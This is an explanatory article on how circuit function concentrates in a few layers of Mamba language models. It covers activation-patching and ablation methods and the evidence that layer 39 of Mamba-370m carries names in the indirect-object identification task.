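# Concentration of circuit function in a few layers of Mamba language models

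## Mamba layers, the three tasks and how a layer's role is measured

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for language models, the programs that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed it as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare the current token with every earlier one. Mamba has no attention and instead processes a text from left to right, carrying forward a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text has become. A Mamba model is a stack of layers of identical design. Mamba-370m has 48 layers and 370 million parameters, and Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers and 2.8 billion parameters.

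That design doesn't give different layers different jobs, but training can. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, disturbed the layers of Mamba-370m one at a time while the model completed sentences with a person's name, and layer 39 mattered far more than nearly all the others. Interpretability researchers call the set of components behind one behaviour a circuit, and this result suggests that much of the circuit is in one layer. How well the result supports that conclusion depends on what the task requires a layer to do and on exactly what the experimenters changed when they disturbed it.

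### Inside one layer

At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it.

At each position t, a layer normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by two learned matrices. Each product is twice as long as the original vector and has 5,120 entries, or channels, in Mamba-2.8b. One product is the main input, and the other is used later as the gate.

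The main input goes through the short convolution, which replaces each channel's current value with a learned weighted sum of that value and the same channel's values at the three previous positions. In Mamba-370m, however, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the weight for the most distant position is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the convolution reaches back only two tokens. The result then goes through SiLU, a smooth nonlinearity that multiplies each value by its own sigmoid.

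Next comes the selective state-space model, or SSM. Each channel has a small memory of its own, the SSM state, which in Mamba-2.8b holds 16 numbers (about 82,000 for the whole layer). Write xₜ for the channel's input at position t, hₜ for its state and yₜ for its output:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ

Aₜ sets how much of each number in the old memory survives, Bₜ sets how strongly the new input enters, and Cₜ sets what the layer reads out. The D term passes the current input straight through. Danielle and Paulo explain in *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works* that Aₜ equals exp(Δₜ A), where A is a learned negative number and Δₜ, the time step, is always positive. The surviving share therefore lies between 0 and 1, so the memory cannot grow without bound. With A = −1, a time step of 0.1 keeps about 90 per cent of the memory, and twenty such steps keep about 14 per cent.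 A single time step of 3 keeps 5 per cent, which amounts to a reset.

Bₜ is Δₜ times a linear function of the input. Gu and Dao's paper gives a more complicated formula, but *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a post on a later version of the architecture, confirms that the code uses this simpler product. The two formulas differ little when Δₜ A is close to zero, and by about 5 per cent when it is −0.1.

The layer is called "selective" because it computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input at each token. It can therefore store a name strongly in memory and store almost nothing from the next ten words. Earlier state-space models could not do this because they used the same values at every position.

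The layer then multiplies the SSM's output, channel by channel, by the SiLU of the gate. A final matrix, the output projection, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream.

Only two of these steps, the short convolution and the SSM, use information from before position t. The matrices, the nonlinearity, the addition and the gate all work on one position at a time; Gu and Dao write that the gate "does not interact along the sequence axis". The convolution takes in the few preceding tokens, and the SSM state holds traces of all of them. Any effect of one token on a later one, called token cross-talk, has to pass through one of these two channels in some layer. For example, information about a name twelve tokens before the end of a prompt can reach the end through the SSM state of a single layer, through the convolutions of six successive layers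 at two tokens per layer, or through some mixture of the two. The architecture permits all of these routes, so only experiments can show which one a trained model uses.

This account holds for the original Mamba. According to the companion post, *Mamba-3 Part 1*, the newer recurrence and some added bias terms seem to serve the same function as the short convolution, so findings about the convolution may not apply to Mamba-3.

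Papers number Mamba's layers differently. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso count from 0 to 47, so their layer 39 is the fortieth in the stack. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, study Mamba-2.8b and count from 1.

### Three tasks

The indirect-object identification (IOI) task comes from work on transformers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The task can be solved by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. For Mamba-370m, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used three names, two of which are repeated in the second clause, because they found that two-name prompts gave misleading results. The model gets about 96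 per cent of the three-name prompts right.

The names in these prompts are random, so the model can't have learned from its training text that the answer is Mary. It has to retrieve the name from the context and move it to the final position. IOI is therefore a retrieval task with an added rule for choosing which name to retrieve. A layer that dominates IOI may help apply the rule, or it may carry earlier words forward in general, in which case it would also matter in many other tasks.

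Factual recall also requires moving information between tokens, but the answer itself must come from the model's weights. Sharma and colleagues use the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", which Mamba-2.8b should continue with "basketball", a word that does not appear in the prompt. The subject's name ends about two tokens before the prediction, so information about Jordan has to cross that gap. An experiment on factual recall can therefore detect the place that holds the fact, the place that moves it, or both.

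In-context copying, also called induction, is the simplest of the three tasks. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the model should predict "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which A is followed by B early in the text and the model should predict B when A appears again. Synthetic tests use a simpler version called associative recall, where the model reads pairs of keys and values and must return the value for a given key.

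In a transformer this takes two attention layers, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why. At the start, nothing links the second "Harry" to the earlier "Potter". The first attention layer therefore copies the preceding "Harry" into the vector at the position of "Potter". The second layer can then match the second "Harry" to that position and retrieve "Potter" from it.

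A single Mamba layer contains parts that could do both. Its short convolution can blend "Harry" into the input at "Potter" just before the SSM writes that input to memory, and at the second "Harry" the readout Cₜ can pick out what the layer stored. *Mamba-3 Part 1* traces the short convolution back to a "shift SSM" in an earlier model, H3, whose designers took the idea from work on induction heads. These parts make copying through one layer possible in Mamba, unlike in a transformer made of attention alone, but pretrained models may not do it that way.

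The tasks also overlap. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 attention heads (separate units of attention) to the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Some of these are induction heads, which help the model detect that a name has occurred before.

### Breaking a layer, and restoring it

In all the main methods, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt, overwrites some internal value partway through, lets the rest of the computation continue as usual and measures the change in the prediction. The methods differ in what replaces the original value.

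Zero ablation replaces a Mamba layer's output with zeros, which removes the layer's contribution, so the residual stream passes the layer unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may depend on the layer's average output as a constant, in which case the damage comes from removing that constant and is weak evidence about the task. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy in practice.

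Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many prompts. This keeps what the prompts share, such as the fact that a name appears at a given position, and erases what varies, such as which name it is. The choice of prompts therefore determines what is erased. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

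Resample ablation needs a second, corrupted prompt that resembles the original but has a different answer. For example, "John gave" becomes "Mary gave", which changes the right continuation to "John". The experimenter saves the internal values from the corrupted run and writes one of them into a run on the original prompt. The layer then works with realistic values that carry the wrong information. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this method for most of their experiments and zero ablation as a cross-check.

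The same exchange also works in reverse. The model runs on the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter restores one value from the clean run to see whether the original answer comes back. Sharma and colleagues do this with Jordan and Pelé. The corrupted prompt yields "soccer", and they test which restored value brings back "basketball". Both directions are called activation patching.

Ablation tests whether a layer's value is necessary for the answer, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two layers working together, ablating either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't recover it because the other is still corrupted. If either layer is enough by itself, ablating one has no effect because the other still produces the answer, while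 restoring one is enough to recover it.

The second case occurs in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the name to the output only after an ablation removes the heads that normally do so. Such compensation tends to be partial; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it made up about 70 per cent of the loss. A layer can therefore look less important than it is, and an ablation that leaves the task intact is weak evidence that the layer played no part in it.

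How a prompt is corrupted can matter as much as the direction. Early work on factual recall in transformers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping one name for another in GPT-2 XL. The peak of importance in the early-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend the swap, which Sharma and colleagues use for Mamba.

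They also examined the practice of restoring several neighbouring layers at once. This typically gave peaks at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, and 75 per cent higher in one set-up with windows of five layers. Sharma and colleagues restore windows of ten layers when they compare the parts of the Mamba layer. A peak in such a plot reflects the combined effect of the layers around it, and its sharpness may be partly an effect of the method.

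### Two scores

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. For IOI the usual measure starts from the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus that of the name that would be right on the corrupted prompt. A difference of 3 means that the model favours the right name by about 20 to 1. The normalized logit difference places a patched run on a scale between the two unpatched ones:

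score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −2.0 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after patching one layer. The score is (−1.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.1. Its meaning depends on the direction of the patch. If the experimenter wrote corrupted values into a clean run, 0.1 is a large effect, because changing one layer moved the logit difference nine tenths of the way to its corrupted value. If the experimenter restored clean values in a corrupted run, 0.1 means the patch did very little. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot 1 minus the score, so the corrupted-into-clean patch would appear as 0.9 on their charts. They also take the absolute value of the denominator, so that a worse answer does not get a higher score on a prompt the model already gets wrong.

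The example also shows why patching from a corrupted prompt is more informative than patching with zeros. A patch that only damaged the model, so that it favored neither name, would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.4. A score of 0.1 requires a higher logit for the wrong name, which damage alone seldom produces.

For factual recall Sharma and colleagues use the indirect effect, which has the same form but takes the probability of the right answer:

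indirect effect = (p patched − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

If "basketball" has probability 0.60 on the clean prompt, 0.02 on the corrupted prompt and 0.31 after a restoring patch, the indirect effect is (0.31 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.5, which means the patch restores half of the lost probability.

The two scores can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In the example above, measuring the log-odds of "basketball" instead of its probability would turn 0.5 into about 0.72. Probabilities exaggerate the step at which an answer becomes the most likely one and shrink the steps before it, which can make a gradual build-up over many layers look like the work of a few. They also hide components that hurt the answer. The corrupted probability in the example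 is 0.02, so it can hardly drop further, and the indirect effect can never fall below −0.03. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right name's logit rose or because the wrong name's fell, so a patch that does general damage to a corrupted run may look like a partial recovery.

### Where the patch goes

A patch at "layer 39" can mean different interventions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso copy the residual stream just before a layer, alter the copy and feed it to that layer alone. The residual stream itself stays unaltered, so all later layers can still read the original information from it. Any change in the answer therefore comes from what this one layer read.

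In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues restore the residual stream itself, which brings back everything that all earlier layers have written at that position. Restoring the stream after the last layer at the last token therefore gives an indirect effect of exactly 1, whichever layers produced the answer. For this reason, they describe the strong effects they find in late layers at the end of the prompt as natural. High values there show that the answer is present by that depth, but not that the layer in question produced it.

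Restoring only one layer's output is an intermediate case. The output belongs to that layer, but in the clean run the layer computed it from inputs that all earlier layers had prepared. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a component deep in the network can restore the behaviour on its own because it passes on the results of others.

Finer interventions separate a layer's role in moving information between tokens from the rest of its work. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write corrupted values into the input of a layer's convolution at all positions. The SSM comes after the convolution, so its input is corrupted too. The layer can then no longer move information between tokens if it differs between the two prompts, though it still moves what they have in common. They call the method a useful proxy, which seems fair. It also corrupts the main path's processing of the current token by itself, leaving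 only the gate clean. Sharma and colleagues instead restore the residual stream at one layer and then hold the SSM outputs at that position to their corrupted values throughout the model. The drop in the indirect effect shows how much of it depended on those outputs.

### What "concentrated in a layer" can mean

The methods support three different claims about a layer. *Necessity* means that the task fails without the layer. *Transport* means that the layer moves the needed information from one token to a later one. *Storage* means that the layer's weights contain the information.

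Necessity is the easiest to show and the least informative. Zhang and Nanda remark that GPT-2's first feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, strongly influences the output whatever the task. Removing it ruins IOI along with everything else, so the result does not show where the model handles names.

Saying that a layer transports information between token positions is a narrower claim than saying that the layer is necessary, since a necessary layer may only process information within each position. Transport is unusually easy to test in Mamba because only the convolution and the SSM can move information between positions.

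Patching gives the weakest evidence for claims about storage. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a module can look critical because it collects or amplifies upstream signals, while the ability itself is stored in other weights. Keeping the prompt fixed, they transplant the weights of one component from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and measure how far an internal signal of instruction-following recovers. In the transformers they studied, the candidates for storage were in shallow layers, while middle layers gathered and routed the signal. Mamba may not divide the work in the same way, but the result shows that the layer where a signal takes effect can be far from the layer that holds its source. Storage is the main question for factual recall, but it hardly matters for IOI, at least for the names, because the prompt supplies them.

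Calling a layer a single-site bottleneck is a strong claim, because it means that information must pass through that layer to reach the answer position. Corrupting the token cross-talk of that layer alone should then bring the normalized logit difference close to 0 across differently worded prompts. The reverse experiment corrupts the cross-talk of all other layers to test whether the layer is also sufficient. If the model can still do the task, that one layer does the whole transport. If it can't, the information passes through several layers in series, and each of them may look like a bottleneck when tested alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard for circuits in general, where restoring the component brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

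When a function is spread across layers, ablating any one of them does little harm, ablating several together does much more, and restoring them one after another gradually recovers the answer. Wang and colleagues found a clear example in GPT-2 small. The model still did well on IOI when they removed any one feed-forward block after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all of them. Single-layer effects can also be small because two layers can each do the whole job. Restoring one layer at a time distinguishes the two cases, because a layer that can do the whole job recovers the full answer, while one that contributes only part of it recovers only that part.

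## Ablating one layer at a time in indirect-object identification

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose Mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did well on IOI. They took four templates, each with three names, from earlier work on transformers. A typical prompt would be "Friends Anna, Paul and Ruth went to the park. Ruth and Anna gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Paul". Every name is a single token.

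Each prompt has a corrupted version that differs by one name and has a different answer. There are five ways to corrupt a prompt. In the table, each letter stands for a name. The three letters before the comma are the names in the first clause, and the two after it are the names in the second.

| Name that changes | Original prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | C A B, A B → C | D A B, A B → D |
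| Second | A C B, A B → C | A D B, A B → D |
| Third | A B C, A B → C | A B D, A B → D |
| Fourth | A B C, A C → B | A B C, B C → A |
| Fifth | A B C, A B → C | A B C, A C → B |

Changing one of the first three names introduces a new person as the answer without changing the pattern of repetition. Patching a layer that only detects repeated names then has little effect, because the layer receives the same information from both prompts. Changing the fourth or fifth name alters which names occur twice but not the first clause.

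### Corrupting what each layer reads

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first resample-ablated each layer's input, one token position at a time. With about 20 tokens per prompt and 48 layers in the model, each corruption needed over 900 patches. They averaged the effect of each patch over 80 examples, using only the three templates in which the names fall at the same positions, and analyzed the five corruptions separately because each affects different positions. The normalized logit difference changed most when they patched layer 0 or layer 39.

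Layer 0's input is the token's embedding, so the patch can only have an effect at the position where the two prompts have different names. Later layers can still read the correct embedding there. If the answer still moves towards the corrupted one, those layers must depend heavily on the information layer 0 added about the name. The experiment doesn't show whether layer 0 changed the vector at the name's own position or sent information forward to later tokens. The same ambiguity applies to layer 39.

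The weak effects of the other 46 layers are harder to interpret because each patch changes only one position. A layer that picks up a name from two neighbouring positions still has one intact copy after the patch.

### Removing layers altogether

As a cross-check, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso set the output of each layer to zero, one layer at a time. This experiment has no corrupted run, so they measured the probability of the right name relative to the four names in the prompt and its corrupted version. The intact model gives the right name 83 per cent on this measure, and a model that had lost all information about the names would give it about 25 per cent. Layers 0 and 39 were again the two indispensable layers.

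Layer 39 matters under both zero and resample ablation, so its importance probably doesn't come only from supplying a constant that later layers depend on. But both experiments tested only IOI, so they can't show whether layer 39 matters as much for ordinary text. The paper lists other tasks, such as comparing numbers, as future work.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then removed layers cumulatively, at each step choosing the layer whose removal reduced accuracy the least. They could remove about half of the layers with minimal loss. GPT-2 small showed the same robustness, so the result isn't specific to Mamba.

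This is somewhat surprising, because every layer learned to read a residual stream that all earlier layers had contributed to. Perhaps all layers read and write in roughly the same format, so a layer can still use what it receives when its neighbours are missing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mention another explanation that fits the ablations better, which is that the format may change only at certain layers, with one format before layer 0, another between layers 0 and 39, and a third after layer 39. Layers 0 and 39 would then be indispensable partly because they translate between formats, and the layers in between could be removed with little effect. They did not test this, and they note that single layers might also be compatible with several formats at once.

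The tolerance probably has more to do with IOI than with spare capacity in the model. In *Mamba-Shedder*, Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025) removed layers from the 64-layer Mamba-2.8b in a similar greedy way. At each step, they measured how much removing each remaining layer raised the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token) on a set of instructions, then took out the layer whose removal raised it least. Average accuracy on seven standard language tests fell from 59.9 to 57.7 per cent after 7 removals, and to 53.8 per cent after 14, little more than a fifth of the layers. The two experiments used different model sizes and chose layers by different criteria, but the comparison suggests that many of the layers Mamba-370m can spare on IOI are useful for other tasks.

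### Which layers must carry information between tokens

To find the layers that move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted the convolution inputs of all 48 layers at once. They then tried restoring each layer in turn, kept the restoration that raised accuracy the most, and repeated this with the remaining layers until accuracy reached about 0.9. They ran this search separately for each pairing of a template with a corruption. Each search produced a small set of layers that move enough information between tokens for the task.

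The search always restored layer 39 first, and that layer had a large effect. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every final set, while layer 0 was absent from 82 per cent of them.

For most prompts, then, layer 0 is vital but doesn't need to carry information between tokens. This is possible because a layer also changes the vector at each token's own position. For example, layer 0 might rewrite the raw embedding of "Paul" into a form that marks it as a person's name, and later layers might depend entirely on that form. Corrupting everything layer 0 reads would destroy this form, but corrupting only what it sends to other tokens would not.

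When the convolution input is corrupted, however, only the gate still receives the right name. If the model does the task anyway, much of what layer 0 contributes about a particular name probably comes through its gate, or the model can do without the rest. Either way, the search supports the conclusion that the model usually doesn't need layer 0's cross-talk.

The same complication makes the role of layer 15 less certain. Restoring its convolution input restores both its cross-talk and its main path's processing in place, so the search doesn't show which of them was needed. Layer 15 may detect the repeated names, but it probably also does something with the name that is the answer, because the search selected it even when the corruption changed the first, second or third name. In those cases, both prompts repeat the same names, so a corrupted layer 15 could still signal the repetition correctly.

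Some layer before 39 must move information between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that a name's second mention is already represented differently from its first when it reaches layer 39, and the convolution there reaches back too few tokens to explain the difference. If layer 39 were a single bottleneck that moved all the information, it would have reached 0.9 by itself, but every set also contained layer 15. The results fit a chain in which earlier layers compare the names and layer 39 brings the right one to the end of the prompt.

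Even when repeated, a greedy search also can't show that a layer is irreplaceable. If two layers could do the same job and one did it slightly better, the search would choose the better one every time, and the other might never appear in a set. A layer that appears in every set is therefore reliably useful, but another layer might be able to replace it. The paper doesn't report how close the runner-up came when layer 39 was chosen. This is a practical concern, because *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) found nearly disjoint sets of components with comparable ablation effects in Mamba-2, for a different behaviour. The evidence that the model needs layer 39 comes from the ablations that disturb that layer and leave the rest of the model intact.

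### The connections around layer 39

Ablating a layer shows its total effect but not which other layers it works with. For that, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treated the model as a network of connections. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the input of layer j contains a separate contribution from each earlier layer i. An experimenter can exchange that contribution alone:

patched input of j = input of j − output of i + corrupted output of i

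The network has 50 nodes (the embedding, the 48 layers and the final output) and 1,225 connections, or edges. Automated Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, tests edges one at a time and needs a run of the model for each. Edge attribution patching is a quicker approximation. It multiplies the difference between the corrupted and the original output of layer i by the gradient at the input of layer j, that is, by how steeply the score changes with each number in that input:

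effect of edge i → j ≈ (corrupted output of i − output of i) · gradient at input of j

If an edge raises one number in the vector by 2 and the score falls by 0.1 for each unit of increase, the estimated contribution is −0.2. The method adds up these terms over the whole vector. The estimate treats the model as linear, which can be badly wrong for a large change. To reduce the error, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the gradient over several runs with the patch only partly applied.

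They ranked the edges by estimated effect and searched for the smallest set that kept accuracy at 85 per cent or more. They then ran ACDC on the resulting graph, with separate edges for parts of each layer such as the gate and the convolution weights. The pruned circuit scored 88 per cent on held-out prompts, with a normalized logit difference of 0.84. Accuracy rose because most of the edges ACDC removed had been making the answer worse.

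In a further version they scored each edge separately at every token position. Layer 39 again stood out, this time for its many connections. Almost every earlier layer feeds into it at the positions of all five names, and most of the few exceptions involve layers 31, 32 and 34. At the final token, several layers between 28 and 38 also feed into layer 39, which writes to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and directly to the model's output.

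The graph also contains edges from layer 39 at earlier positions, such as the word "gave". Removing all of them reduced accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent and the normalized logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these edges are mostly spurious or that other parts of the model compensate for their removal. Either way, an edge can survive the selection even if removing it has little effect, so the number of edges is a poor measure of how widely the computation is distributed.

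Still, layer 39 depends on other layers in the graph. The embedding and layer 0 send the names to most of the layers up to layer 40. Layers 1, 3, 5 and 9 receive names only from those two and pass their results only to layer 39, while layers 28, 31, 32, 33, 34 and 40 belong to a more tangled group whose layers connect to one another. Layer 15 stands out here, as it did in the cross-talk search. The most natural reading is that many layers each add a little to the representation of the names, and that layer 39 reads the accumulated result. That would also explain why the model can lose so many layers one after another, since no single addition matters much.

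The eight layers after 39 are largely unexplained. In the selected graph, no names reach layers 41 to 47 directly from the embedding or from layer 0, so any information about the names in those layers must come through other layers. Layer 39 is a direct source for at least four of them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open how the later layers turn layer 39's output at the final token into a prediction, and how the cross-talk before layer 39 works. The evidence that information passes through layer 39 is much stronger than the evidence for any account of how the model picks the right name.

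### Compensation after an ablation

All of these experiments are harder to interpret because the rest of the network may behave differently when one part is removed, as the backup heads of GPT-2 small do. When Wang and colleagues removed all of that model's name movers, the heads that normally copy the answer to the end of the prompt, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, had encouraged this redundancy.

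A transformer can partly compensate for an ablated layer even if it was trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained this way. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the predicted word and by how much that logit fell after a resample ablation of the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should usually be larger, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, after they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before, which partly made up for the loss.

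There is less agreement about the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes several mechanisms, including neurons in the last feed-forward layer that change their contribution when an attention head is ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that some components, which they call counterweights, always push against a signal in proportion to its strength, and that nothing new switches on after an ablation. An ablation that weakens the signal also weakens this opposition, so the answer suffers less than expected. To test this, they gradually varied the signal from its original value to its value on the opposite prompt, and found that most components responded almost linearly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed this pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

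Both accounts are based on transformers, and Mamba may behave differently. If Mamba does compensate for an ablated layer, the large effect of layer 39 would be an underestimate, and the other layers could matter more than their small effects indicate. The evidence that layer 39 is important is therefore stronger than the evidence that the other layers hardly matter.

Ahmad and colleagues also note that zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by a different amount, which depends on the data. A difference in effect size between two methods may therefore reflect the strength of the intervention. Zero and resample ablation gave the same two layers in Mamba-370m, and that agreement is more trustworthy than a comparison of effect sizes.

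### The circuit in GPT-2 small, and other Mamba models

In GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, the IOI circuit uses heads in several layers. Some early heads detect that a name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 move this information from the repeated name to the end of the prompt, where it makes three name movers in layers 9 and 10 attend less to that name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the final position.

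Mamba-370m appears to do the last part of this task mainly in one layer, but comparing 26 heads with one layer exaggerates the contrast with GPT-2 small. A head is only part of a layer, and a Mamba layer has many channels that could do different things. The main name movers in GPT-2 small occupy just two layers. They are also at a similar depth, since layer 39 is the fortieth of 48 and layer 9 is the tenth of 12. A more telling difference is that GPT-2 small performs almost as well without its name movers, whereas Mamba-370m performs much worse without layer 39. This comparison is also imperfect, because Wang and colleagues removed only three heads and left the rest of those layers working.

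Wang and colleagues also tested their transformer circuit more strictly, by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two responded alike. The match was good for randomly chosen components. But when they searched for components that would break the match, they found sets for which the two differed by 87 per cent of the original logit difference. So the circuit of 26 heads missed important parts, even though it reproduces most of the behaviour. Nobody seems to have run a comparable search on the Mamba circuit.

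They also tested prompts with an added sentence that repeats the name of the intended recipient. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23 per cent of these, up from less than 1 per cent without the addition. They used 15 templates. The four used for Mamba have the same order of names and nearly the same wording, so it is uncertain whether layer 39 would dominate on a prompt with an extra sentence or a different structure. The Mamba prompts also use only single-token names. Many real names take two or more tokens, which the model has to combine before it can treat them as one person. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer does some of this combining. Layer 0 of Mamba-370m may do the same, but single-token names would not have required it.

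*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an independent patching experiment on GPT-2 small, using 30 pairs of prompts, in which the three name movers found by Wang and colleagues again had the strongest positive effects. No one appears to have published a similar check of the Mamba result, whether in another size of Mamba or in Mamba-2. The evidence for layer 39 comes from one model and one paper, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso presented at an ICML workshop in 2024. The closest work on another Mamba model, *Towards Universality* (2024), examined layers 0 to 24 and found the largest effect at layer 17 and a weaker one at layer 20. It studied induction, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the IOI result.

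There is some reason to expect Mamba-2 to differ. Muñoz and colleagues also removed only the SSMs, which carry information over long distances, and kept the rest of each layer. Removing 16 of the 64 SSMs from Mamba-2.8b lowered average accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while removing 16 from the similarly sized Mamba2-2.7b lowered it by only 0.4 points. Mamba-2.8b lost more accuracy this way than when 14 complete layers were removed, so part of the damage may come from the disturbed layers adding unsuitable values to the residual stream rather than from the loss of long-distance information. Even so, the difference between the models is large enough that it is unsafe to assume Mamba-2 distributes the movement of names over its layers as Mamba-370m does.

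## What layer 39 does with names

The ablations show that Mamba-370m needs layer 39 (the fortieth of its 48 layers, since numbering starts at 0) for IOI, but a layer can be necessary without carrying out a specific step of the task. To find out what layer 39 does, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso intervened on the separate steps inside it. The examples below use one of their prompts, "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...", for which the right answer is "Lucas". The corrupted prompt has "Martha" instead of "Lucas", which makes "Martha" the right answer.

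### Names enter the memory one token late

When the SSM processes a token, it adds a contribution to its state. In Mamba-370m, each layer's state has 2,048 channels with 16 numbers each, and the contribution has the same shape. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso got their first clue by computing the cosine similarity between each token's contribution and the state at every position. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the layer keeps a token's contribution, later states should stay similar to it. In the resulting plots, lines stood out one token after each name, for example at the comma after "Isaac" and at "and" after "Lucas". Lines also appeared one token after other kinds of entities.

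These plots are not causal evidence, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso advise against relying on them too heavily. A state can resemble one token's contribution because other tokens contributed something similar. Information that remains in the state affects the answer only if the layer later reads it out. A high similarity may also be close to the baseline. In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang examined heads (groups of channels that share one time step) that respond to both newlines and the start of a text. The cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.9, but comparison sets matched for size and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86. Ablating the heads that respond to both also did not reproduce the effects of ablating heads that respond only to the start of a text.

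Even taken at face value, the plots fit two explanations. An earlier layer might have copied "Lucas" into the residual stream at "and", where layer 39 then found it. Alternatively, layer 39 might have moved the name itself with its short convolution. In each channel, that convolution computes

cₜ = w₀ xₜ + w₋₁ xₜ₋₁ + w₋₂ xₜ₋₂ + constant

where xₜ is the channel's value at position t before the convolution. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call each of the three weighted terms a slice. They patched one slice at one position with its value from the corrupted run and left the other slices intact. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the effect at "and" would appear in the w₀ slice, because the vector at "and" would already contain it. If layer 39 moves the name, the effect should appear in the w₋₁ slice, which takes in the previous token.

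The effect appeared in the w₋₁ slice. "Lucas" also enters the convolution through the w₀ slice at its own position and through the w₋₂ slice at "Lauren", but the layer relies on w₋₁ to pick up the name. The ACDC search reproduced this result.

An appendix to *Towards Universality* reports an early IOI test on Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers. The researchers changed both names in the prompt and patched the SSM input at each layer and position. Only patches at the token directly after a name changed the answer. Because the patched values had already gone through the convolution, this test can't show which layer moved the name. It does show that the delay isn't unique to Mamba-370m. The researchers also found the delay when Mamba-130m copied repeated text.

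Neither group knows why the delay occurs. It doesn't seem to depend on where the name ends, because when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried names of several tokens, the lines in the similarity plots were always one position after the first token. This is weak evidence, since it comes from the plots alone.

### Swapping one name for another

If layer 39 picks up a name at a known position, it should be possible to change the name there. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran a large set of IOI prompts and recorded the layer's SSM input one token after each name. *Mamba Lens*, Phylliida's documentation of the software they used, defines this input as the convolution's output after the SiLU nonlinearity. It is the last value before the name enters the state.

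They averaged 50 to 100 recordings for each combination of a name and a position. For example, "Lucas" had separate averages as the second and third name in the prompt. Averaging preserves what the recordings have in common, mainly the name and its position, and largely cancels what varies, such as the other people mentioned.

They used the averages in two ways. The simpler one overwrites the SSM input at "and" with the average for "Martha". The other changes only the part that belongs to the name:

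new input = old input − average for "Lucas" + average for "Martha"

Overwriting worked adequately. Subtracting and adding changed the answer to the desired name more than 95 per cent of the time. Subtracting and adding probably works better because it preserves whatever else the vector contained about the prompt. In the chart of these results, a success means that the new name's logit was higher than the original name's, so a third word could have scored higher than both.

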